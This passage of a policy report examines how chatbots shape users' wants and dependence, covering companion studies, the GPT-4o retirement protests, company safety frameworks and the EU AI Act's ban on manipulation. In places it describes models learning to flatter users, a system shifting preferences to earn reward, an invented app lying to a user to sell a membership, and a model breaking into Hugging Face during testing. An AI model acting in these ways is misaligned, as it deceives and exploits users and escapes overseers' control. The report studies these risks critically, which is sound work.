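He is better off if judged by his wishes afterwards. This standard respects the man who lives with the result, but the chatbot may have helped form his opinion of it. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's enjoyment of a friendly chatbot declined while their attachment to it grew, so wanting to keep a companion is weak evidence of still enjoying it.

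A third standard is what Martin would endorse on informed reflection. He would need to know whether the company had trained the chatbot to keep him talking, and what happens to newcomers like him who don't use one. He might regret missing the choir if most of them have friends after six months, but endorse his choice if most are still alone. Nobody can observe this better-informed Martin, though, and whoever describes him may attribute their own values to him.

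Instead of asking Martin whether he approves of the change, a psychologist could measure his wellbeing with a loneliness questionnaire or by counting his meetings with people. His questionnaire score has improved, but he meets people less often. Someone has to choose which measure to use, and if that person isn't Martin, the objection from autonomy applies again.

| Standard | Verdict on Martin | Main weakness |
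|---|---|---|
| His wishes before use | Mostly worse off | Holds people to views they may have good reason to outgrow |
| His wishes after use | Better off | Approves of any influence that wins the user over |
| What he would endorse on informed reflection | Depends on what he would have done without the chatbot | Nobody can observe it |
| An outside measure of wellbeing | Less lonely, but more isolated | Someone else picks the measure |

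The four standards do agree about many other people. If a man wanted to keep his job, lost it because of late-night conversations with a chatbot, is ill from lack of sleep and wishes he had never started talking to it, he is worse off by all four. A safety category could cover his case without settling Martin's.

### When a system can change what people want

The disagreement matters more when developers train a system to satisfy its users, because one way to satisfy people is to change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

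They start with a standard model called a Markov decision process. At each step, a system takes an action, its surroundings change and it receives a reward. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants and never changes.

Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The total is then:

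**Total reward = R<sub>θ</sub>(step 1) + R<sub>θ</sub>(step 2) + … + R<sub>θ</sub>(last step)**

Someone now has to decide which θ should judge each step.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which is valued at 0. Bob normally values being shown the theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values being shown them at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to normal. The table covers three days.

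| Whose preferences count | Conspiracy theories every day | Doing nothing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Conspiracy theories |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Conspiracy theories |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the day-by-day rule. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished replies resembles the rule that uses Bob's final preferences, which may help explain why such models flatter users.

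Using Bob's initial preferences as the standard fails if he already believes in conspiracy theories. By that standard, the best policy is to keep him believing in them, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The standard can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

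Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. One uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, but then the system can't help them improve on those preferences, and it would still push the reluctant poet into poetry. A stricter rule has the system serve people's current preferences without changing how those preferences would have developed, which often leaves it with nothing useful to do. Making the system look only one step ahead prevents slow manipulation but not clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. Another option is to declare one set of preferences correct, for instance after removing a person's biases, but then somebody has to choose that set.

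The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. It would probably also deny Martin his companion, since he would have objected to it when he first arrived in town. It could also rule out a tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to love reading.

The paper's examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows everyone's preferences, but this strengthens their point, because the difficulty remains even then. Their model has no direct way to express a wish about being influenced, such as a smoker's wish to lose the craving.

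They also point out that the same numbers would fit if Bob were a man who dreads exercise classes until he has been to one and then loves them. Most people would welcome that influence, so the numbers alone cannot distinguish manipulation from education. Someone has to look at how the change came about, including what the person knew and whether they could have refused.

### Evidence that companions help

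Companion chatbots can briefly relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to an AI, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 34 to 27 among those who talked to the AI and from 38 to 31 among those who talked to a person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. In a week-long experiment, people who chatted daily were a few points less lonely after their sessions than a control group that only answered questions, but the gap did not grow during the week.

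Longer trials are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 first-year students who, every day for two weeks, either chatted with a supportive AI, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, though the chatbot improved students' mood compared with the diary. The researchers note that students have many chances to meet people, and that an AI companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

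The trial by Guingrich and Graziano found no overall benefit from the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games given to the control group had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This counts against the idea that most people who try AI companions get hooked, though volunteers paid to chat for ten minutes a day may be less susceptible than people who seek a companion out.

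The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* considers the evidence of benefit stronger for structured therapy chatbots than for companion chatbots. It reports that harms such as displaced relationships have been documented in some groups, but nobody has measured how often companion chatbots cause them across the population.

People who already use AI every day may respond differently from people who start for a study. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty of them. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to make a typical participant less lonely than about 54% of the group instead of 50%.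 The two-week group also met more people in person, but their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change detectably.

This is a direct test of a behavioural effect, but it is weak evidence about Martin because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Participants also knew they were taking a break, and some may have made a special effort to see people. Among those who described how their social lives had changed, 42% reported little or no change and 42% reported an improvement.

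A break like this also roughly approximates informed reflection, because it lets people compare life with and without the system. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group reported feeling more autonomous and spending less time on AI than the one-day group. But the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference, so it is unclear whether the two-week group had changed its habits.

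The longest study of companion users is correlational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, users who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Both associations come from that second survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots.

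The evidence supports Martin's report that the chatbot makes his evenings less lonely, but it gives little reason to expect the relief to last, and some reason to think that texting another newcomer would have helped him more.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days, after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that newer models offered more warmth and customisation and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure covers all users, it includes people on free accounts, who could not choose GPT-4o.

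Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote a farewell to "Hugh", their name for the model. Only 31 posts used strong language to describe the change as forced or imposed, but 52% of them mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The protest was therefore partly about losing a companion and partly about users having no say in the change.

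The movement to save GPT-4o lasted for months. Wu collected 61,846 original posts up to March 2026, and National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* mentions a petition with a reported 20,000 signatures. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in October some supporters were asking OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so that others could preserve it.

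These protests are good evidence that some adults valued GPT-4o and felt its loss deeply. We can't infer much from them about how many did, since Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. They also cannot show that the model was good for its users. Someone may campaign for a companion because it helped them through a depression, or because they can't do without it.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. This is possible, but the argument is dangerous without further evidence. If users' contentment is taken as evidence that a chatbot has captured them, and their distress as evidence that it has harmed them, nothing they say could count in its favour. Users also complain about replacements for ordinary reasons. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI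 sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans of GPT-5.6 objected in November 2026 that its successor was inferior.

Taking away an AI companion can also do harm. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 occasions when companies changed, restricted or closed one. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts in related Reddit communities rose immediately afterwards. Several of these reactions were stronger when the change removed features that sustained the relationship. The study measured posts, not people's health, and distressed users may simply have posted more. Except where users lost access completely, it included only changes with a documented negative reaction, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical change.

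A company that withdraws an AI companion to protect its users should take into account the distress this causes, which it may be able to reduce by warning them in advance. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they had been warned that an AI interaction would end, particularly if they were strongly attached. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement. The #keep4o movement complained in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that this was not the "plenty of notice" users had been led to expect.

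## How AI companies' safety frameworks treat behavioural effects

The companies that build the most capable AI models check them under two separate systems. A severe-risk framework lists abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as designing a biological weapon, and commits the company to safeguards when a model acquires them. In ordinary product testing, the company scores a model's replies on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm, and publishes results in a system card when it releases the model. Companies have mostly put mass manipulation in the first system and users' dependence on AI in the second, while users' loss of skills has no obvious place in either.

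Where a company places a risk affects what it does when test results are bad. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached "critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its severe-risk framework. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and added monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it also reported results on emotional reliance, but it did not name a score that would have delayed the release.

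### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. It graded each risk on four levels and allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The levels for persuasion compared a model with human persuaders.

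| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

The scale was based on the argument that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as talking to voters one at a time, whereas a model could produce content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost.

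The lower half of this scale is much easier to test than the upper half. Researchers can compare a model with an op-ed, but they have no obvious way to compare it with a country-wide change agent. In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems moved opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, which puts them above "medium" but not clearly at "high". Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to decide whether such systems were "high" before releasing them.

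OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI stated that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, without going through them one by one. A rough attempt to do so, with dependence added for comparison, looks like this:

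| Criterion | Mass propaganda | Dependence among ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path leads to severe harm | Yes, for example through political violence | Yes, if rare grave injuries add up across a huge user base |
| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for that harm | Partly, since trials measure opinions and small actions | Partly, since trials measure attachment more often than injury |
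| Severe: the harm could reach the threshold | Possibly | Possibly: one grave injury per 100,000 users would be 7,000 people among 700 million |
| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, though cheap one-to-one conversation is new | Doubtful, since people also became dependent on games |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: felt at once, or beyond repair | Usually not | Usually not, except for deaths |

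The last criterion, that a harm be either instantaneous or permanent, is the hardest for behavioural effects to meet. A habit can take three months to form, and most people can give up a habit or relearn a skill. The criterion makes sense for a document about catastrophes, where an early response may be the only one possible. But it excludes slow, repairable harm, however large the total.

OpenAI gave two further reasons. It argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where content comes from. It also had other ways to deal with persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

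*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the change was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was troubled that companies might lower a risk's priority just as their systems approached it. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision. He thought the terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, which is hard to test for before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

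His defence works well in the case of propagandists, because OpenAI can look for networks of accounts that spread the same message and ban them. It works less well for a case raised by Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, who told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children. If a chatbot talks a lonely 13-year-old out of seeing her friends, no user has broken the terms of service, so OpenAI can't address the harm by banning accounts.

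The blogger thezvi made the most detailed objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", its term for risks that need more study before the company can track them. The blogger accepted that a company can leave out harms that people can repair once they appear. But persuasion might prevent the repair, because people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the effects. A model at the old "critical" level could presumably also persuade its testers that it was harmless.

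There is little current evidence for this scenario. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, most of the effect of AI conversations on opinions faded within months, whereas the scenario has people defending their new views against correction. But the objection concerns future models, and a preparedness framework is meant to measure an ability before it becomes dangerous. OpenAI could have answered most of the complaint with little effort by keeping persuasion as a research category.

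### The return of manipulation in 2026

OpenAI returned to manipulation a year later in a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It published the framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for the first three but not for harmful manipulation, where it states only that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

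The new framework therefore names manipulation as a risk but sets no threshold for it. Its definition also focuses mainly on organised campaigns. It refers to the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and the examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated efforts to sway the public. The severe harms the framework covers include more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year, most people would count them as 60 incidents, each far below the 50-death figure.

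OpenAI's preference for monitoring is reasonable, because dependence and lost skills take months to appear and a test in the week before release could easily miss them. But monitoring detects only the problems that staff look for, so a search for coordinated accounts will not identify a user who has stopped seeing his friends.

OpenAI has also begun to rewrite its main framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had concluded in August that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. The announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and computer security, with no mention of persuasion or effects on users. On 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was critical for cybersecurity, the company still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI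 risk*, an overview from 18 November, covers containing models during research, testing their alignment, and protecting against misuse and misalignment. The rewrite has so far responded to models that attack computers, which is understandable after the break-in, but it has not brought behavioural effects any closer to inclusion in the severe-risk system.

### Emotional reliance as a baseline test

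OpenAI addressed dependence through product testing. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) announced that emotional reliance would be added to the baseline safety tests for future models, along with non-suicidal mental health emergencies. The company looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is close to the definition of dependence used here, but it doesn't include trouble cutting down on use.

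More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, for example by writing ideal replies and rating replies from different models. OpenAI put its conclusions into a detailed guide to good and bad replies, then used it to train and grade the model.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 700 million weekly users, 0.15% would be about a million people. Small detection errors can greatly distort this estimate because the condition is rare. Suppose that only 0.05% of users are attached, and that the detection system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag about 0.145% of users, close to the published estimate, but more than two-thirds of them would be false alarms. The numbers in this example are invented, but OpenAI warns of the same problem. The system could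 also miss people, such as someone who consults a chatbot about every meal and message but never expresses affection for it.

OpenAI measured the improvement from its October update in three ways.

| Measure of emotional-reliance replies | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 94% (the pass rate rose from 50% to 97%) |
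| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with an older one, so their figure is not strictly comparable with the others. It still suggests that a 97% pass rate does not mean the problem is nearly solved. OpenAI trained the model on the same guide it used for grading, so part of the rise may come from the model learning the marking scheme. The choice of test cases probably contributed to the rise too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and a new model with different weaknesses would do better on them even if it were no better overall.

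The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often. When they rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They would have agreed 50% of the time if each had called half the replies undesirable at random. A score of 97% measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's guide, and some of the guide's requirements are open to professional dispute.

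The addendum reports that between August and October, the model's score on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6%, while its accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. A tester who measured only accuracy would have missed this improvement in how the model handled emotionally attached users, and would also miss a change for the worse.

All of these figures describe the model's replies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they would rather talk to an AI than to real people. The model replies kindly that its role is to add to what people give the user, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. The user might then ring a friend or chat with the model for another hour, but the reply would get the same score either way. OpenAI has studied users directly, most notably in its four-week trial with MIT, but its baseline test does not show whether users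 of the October model became any less dependent than users of the August one.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

By September 2026, OpenAI was routinely testing its models for emotional reliance. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety evaluations, which again used difficult conversations. Astra did better than Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's separate tests for users under 18. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities; the other categories were self-harm, sexual content, gore, and emotional reliance.

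OpenAI's rules are stricter for teenagers than for adults, which partly answers the objection from autonomy. With users of any age, the model should not encourage relationships that are exclusive or foster dependency. With users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, it must also refuse romantic role play and must not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, the model should point them towards parents, teachers or other trusted people. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions, and gives parents some controls.

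These rules protect teenagers only if the company identifies them as under 18. A 15-year-old who the software decides is an adult gets the adult rules. OpenAI ran the tests with the under-18 protections switched on, so they don't measure how well the software identifies teenagers.

Improving on the previous model is also a weak standard, because a developer can meet it every time and still have a product that does harm. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for its models' underlying behaviour but gives no number for emotional reliance. The company introduces its rules for teenagers by saying that AI can help them learn and build new skills, but none of the six tests checks whether they do, so the scores would not have reflected the effect on the Turkish pupils who learned less with an ordinary chatbot.

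### Google's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, Google added manipulation to its severe-risk framework, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

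Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026), keeps the level and marks it as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

This wording usefully covers what people do as well as what they believe, and allows for influence that builds up over many exchanges. It also includes a counterfactual comparison, much like the one that defines a behavioural effect. However, Google doesn't specify which contexts count as high-stakes or how large a change counts as substantial. Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind begin to measure this, but they involved small sums and single conversations.

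The consequences under Google's framework are much firmer than in product testing. Google runs early-warning tests, and an alert triggers a closer assessment before the model reaches the level. Once a model has reached it, Google may release the model to the public only after a governance body has judged, based on a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google recommends fairly light protection against theft of such a model, partly because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Keeping the risk in the framework with lighter protection seems better than treating slowness as grounds for leaving a risk out, as OpenAI's criteria do.

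In April 2026, Google also added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe. It defined them for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but not for manipulation. No tracked level would therefore cover a model that did moderate damage to many users' judgement, although Google may extend the tier to other risks.

#### What a misuse heading leaves out

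Google classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's critical abilities to cause harm. This definition covers a foreign government that runs thousands of persuasive chatbots before an election. A chatbot that has learned to flatter because users reward flattery, as happened with the GPT-4o update, falls outside it because no threat actor is involved.

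Only some of the safeguards that Google lists for misuse, such as further safety training, would also help when a chatbot harms the person using it. Others, including moderating accounts, verifying users and detecting attempts to get round a model's restrictions, are meant to stop users who may be attackers. Suspending the account of a user whom the chatbot has harmed punishes the victim, and may cause the kind of distress that Do and colleagues found after companies withdrew AI companions.

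Unintended manipulation does not necessarily meet Google's tracked level for misalignment, the framework's other main heading. That level concerns models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that they might seriously undermine human control. A model that flatters its users against their interests is arguably misaligned in the ordinary sense, but it can still be entirely obedient.

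One possible argument for classifying behavioural effects as misuse, that severe harm requires someone to direct it, is plausible for elections but much less so for dependence or lost judgement. A propagandist pushes millions of people in one direction, whereas a flattering chatbot agrees with each user about something different, so its effects on society may largely cancel out. This reasoning applies poorly to dependence and lost judgement because every copy of the model has the same fault, and harm to one user does not offset harm to another.

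The safety case and formal release decision in Google's framework apply to manipulation by an enemy but not to accidental manipulation. Google describes the framework as an addition to its wider AI responsibility practices, so the company may still address effects that the framework leaves out.

### Anthropic's tests of user wellbeing

Anthropic defines bad reliance more fully. Under the January 2026 version of its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that is against a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. This is the third of the standards applied to Martin, and it has the same weakness, since Claude has to guess what a better-informed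 user would want. However, the standard covers lost skills, which OpenAI's test of emotional reliance does not.

Anthropic's standard safety evaluations cover user wellbeing alongside its usage policy, bias and integrity. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed similarly to earlier models overall, but showed some regressions in how they responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. It described Claude Mythos 5.1's results across the full set of evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

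When product testing found the regressions, Anthropic largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation on its own website. It also planned to correct the training of later models. Changing the prompt is a quick and reasonable fix for people who use the website, but it would not automatically help users of a companion app built on the same model, because the company that makes the app writes its own system prompt. By comparison, a model that crosses one of Google's critical levels cannot go on general release until a governance body has reviewed the safety case.

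### What the largest companies acknowledge

OpenAI and Anthropic pay unusual attention to these effects. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge about AI risks. They took the 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900, and collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to search the relevant passages for 24 kinds of risk, and human reviewers checked its classifications. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

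| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 18% | 3.6% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI | 15% | 2.4% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |

The last two rows are the closest to behavioural effects. Over-reliance includes emotional dependence and misplaced trust, and loss of human agency includes people who hand over key decisions or become "cognitively enfeebled". Far fewer companies acknowledged either of these than acknowledged bias, reliability or security. A company could qualify for the over-reliance row just by warning that staff might trust a wrong answer, so the share that acknowledged emotional dependence may be below 6%.

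Low figures are unsurprising for some companies in the sample, since an oil producer, for example, has little reason to discuss companion chatbots, and 32% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. The differences between rows are more informative than the overall level, because every company had the same opportunity to mention each risk. However, an oil producer's engineers can lose skills to AI as easily as anyone else's, and only companies in the information sector, such as software and telecommunications firms, acknowledged a loss of human agency.

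Saeri and colleagues stress that disclosure is an imperfect guide to what companies do, because a firm may manage a risk without disclosing it or mention a risk without acting on it. The sample also left out AI developers not listed on a stock exchange, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it cannot show how typical those two are of chatbot companies.

The researchers want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, plus those that matter most in their sector. They cite climate reporting as a precedent. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. Emissions are measured in tonnes, but a company required to report on over-reliance would first have to decide what to measure.

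## How laws and public risk frameworks treat behavioural effects

Laws and public risk frameworks give a company little help in choosing which behavioural effects to measure. Most of the main ones now mention manipulation, dependence or over-reliance, but they treat these effects very differently. The European Union bans some forms of manipulation and asks developers of the most capable models to manage other forms as a systemic risk. California, New York and China regulate companion chatbots as a type of product. Other public documents mostly list behavioural effects as one category of risk among several.

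### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some practices whatever their benefits, and two of the bans concern users' behaviour. Point (a) covers manipulating or deceiving anyone, and point (b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

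The final text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, sets four main conditions for point (a):

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- **Distorted behaviour:** the techniques aim at "materially distorting the behaviour" of one or more people, or have that effect without anyone aiming at it.
- **Impaired decision:** they do so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
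- **Significant harm:** the result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

Some papers still quote the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, which covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, and only physical or psychological harm. The final version also covers other techniques, unintended distortion and financial harm.

The third condition contains the same counterfactual comparison as the definition of a behavioural effect, but the law requires less proof than a scientist would. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* require a plausible causal link and accept harm that is likely but has not yet happened. Their "average" person standard comes from consumer law, where authorities do not have to show that any particular percentage of people changed their behaviour. If manipulation is personalised,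 an authority can consider its effect on a specific individual instead.

The guidelines also state that manipulation does not require intent, citing the paper by Carroll and colleagues on how systems can learn manipulative techniques from their training data. A chatbot that learned to manipulate because human raters rewarded it could therefore break the law even if nobody wanted it to. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

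Two limits considerably narrow the ban in Article 5. The ban does not cover manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The European Commission also wants regulators to interpret the article narrowly because the fines are so high, but its guidelines are not binding, so a court could interpret the ban differently.

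### Two companion apps under Article 5

Elena, an invented user, talks to a companion app every night. One evening it tells her that the company will erase the app's memory of her on Friday unless she buys a lifetime membership for 15,000 euros. The company has no such plan, but the app learned in training that messages like this increase sales. Elena borrows the money to buy the membership.

Martin, the divorced newcomer who never joined the choir, uses a different app. It is warm, truthful and always available, and nobody has trained it to keep him from leaving.

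| Condition in point (a) | Elena | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A false deadline that plays on her attachment | Friendly, truthful replies |
| Distorted behaviour | She takes out a loan and pays | He stays in, though he might have done so anyway |
| Impaired decision | She decides on the basis of a lie | He knows what the app is and makes many small choices |
| Significant harm | A debt she may struggle to repay | Fewer meetings with people, but less loneliness |

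Elena's case probably meets every condition, although an authority would have to decide whether the debt is significant for her. Martin's probably fails the first one, so the authority would not consider whether he has lost anything by staying at home.

The European Commission's guidelines describe two companion apps, one that falls under the ban and one that does not. The first, which the Commission uses to illustrate psychological harm, uses emotional cues to make people dependent and encourages "addiction-like behaviour", with possible harms that include suicidal behaviour. The second has a human-like design that makes users more engaged, but does not otherwise manipulate them in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. These examples cover the extreme cases but do not specify how much dependence is unhealthy, which a developer would need to know.

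The guidelines don't exclude Martin's dependence just because it developed slowly. They recognise that psychological harm can accumulate and that addiction-like behaviour may take time to do damage. If company records showed that training had rewarded the app for stopping lonely users from leaving, the app might meet the first condition after all. The authority would then have to show significant harm. Lasting or irreversible harm usually qualifies, but Martin's may be neither, since he could still join the choir. The company could also point to his divorce and his move, because the guidelines exclude changes caused by outside events that it could not reasonably have foreseen.

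The European Commission says that loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation under point (b), since anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness can therefore break the law only under point (a), which, unlike point (b), requires an impaired decision.

The outcome could be different if Martin were 12. The guidelines describe human-like systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they stay, and games that use unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. They list possible harms including weaker social skills, impaired learning, less sleep and less face-to-face contact. Lost meetings with friends, which count for little in an adult's case, are therefore part of the harm to a child. An ordinary homework chatbot that gives a pupil the answers would probably still be legal, even if the pupil learns less, because it exploits no weakness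 in the usual sense.

The exceptions fit the view that influence can be good for people. Recital 29 of the Act protects lawful medical treatment and ordinary advertising. The guidelines treat a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking as unlikely to cause significant harm, since any discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. Under the hidden-influence account, that chatbot may well be manipulative, but its outcome keeps it outside Article 5's ban on manipulation.

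### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, and signatories must assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises influence over several turns of conversation and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

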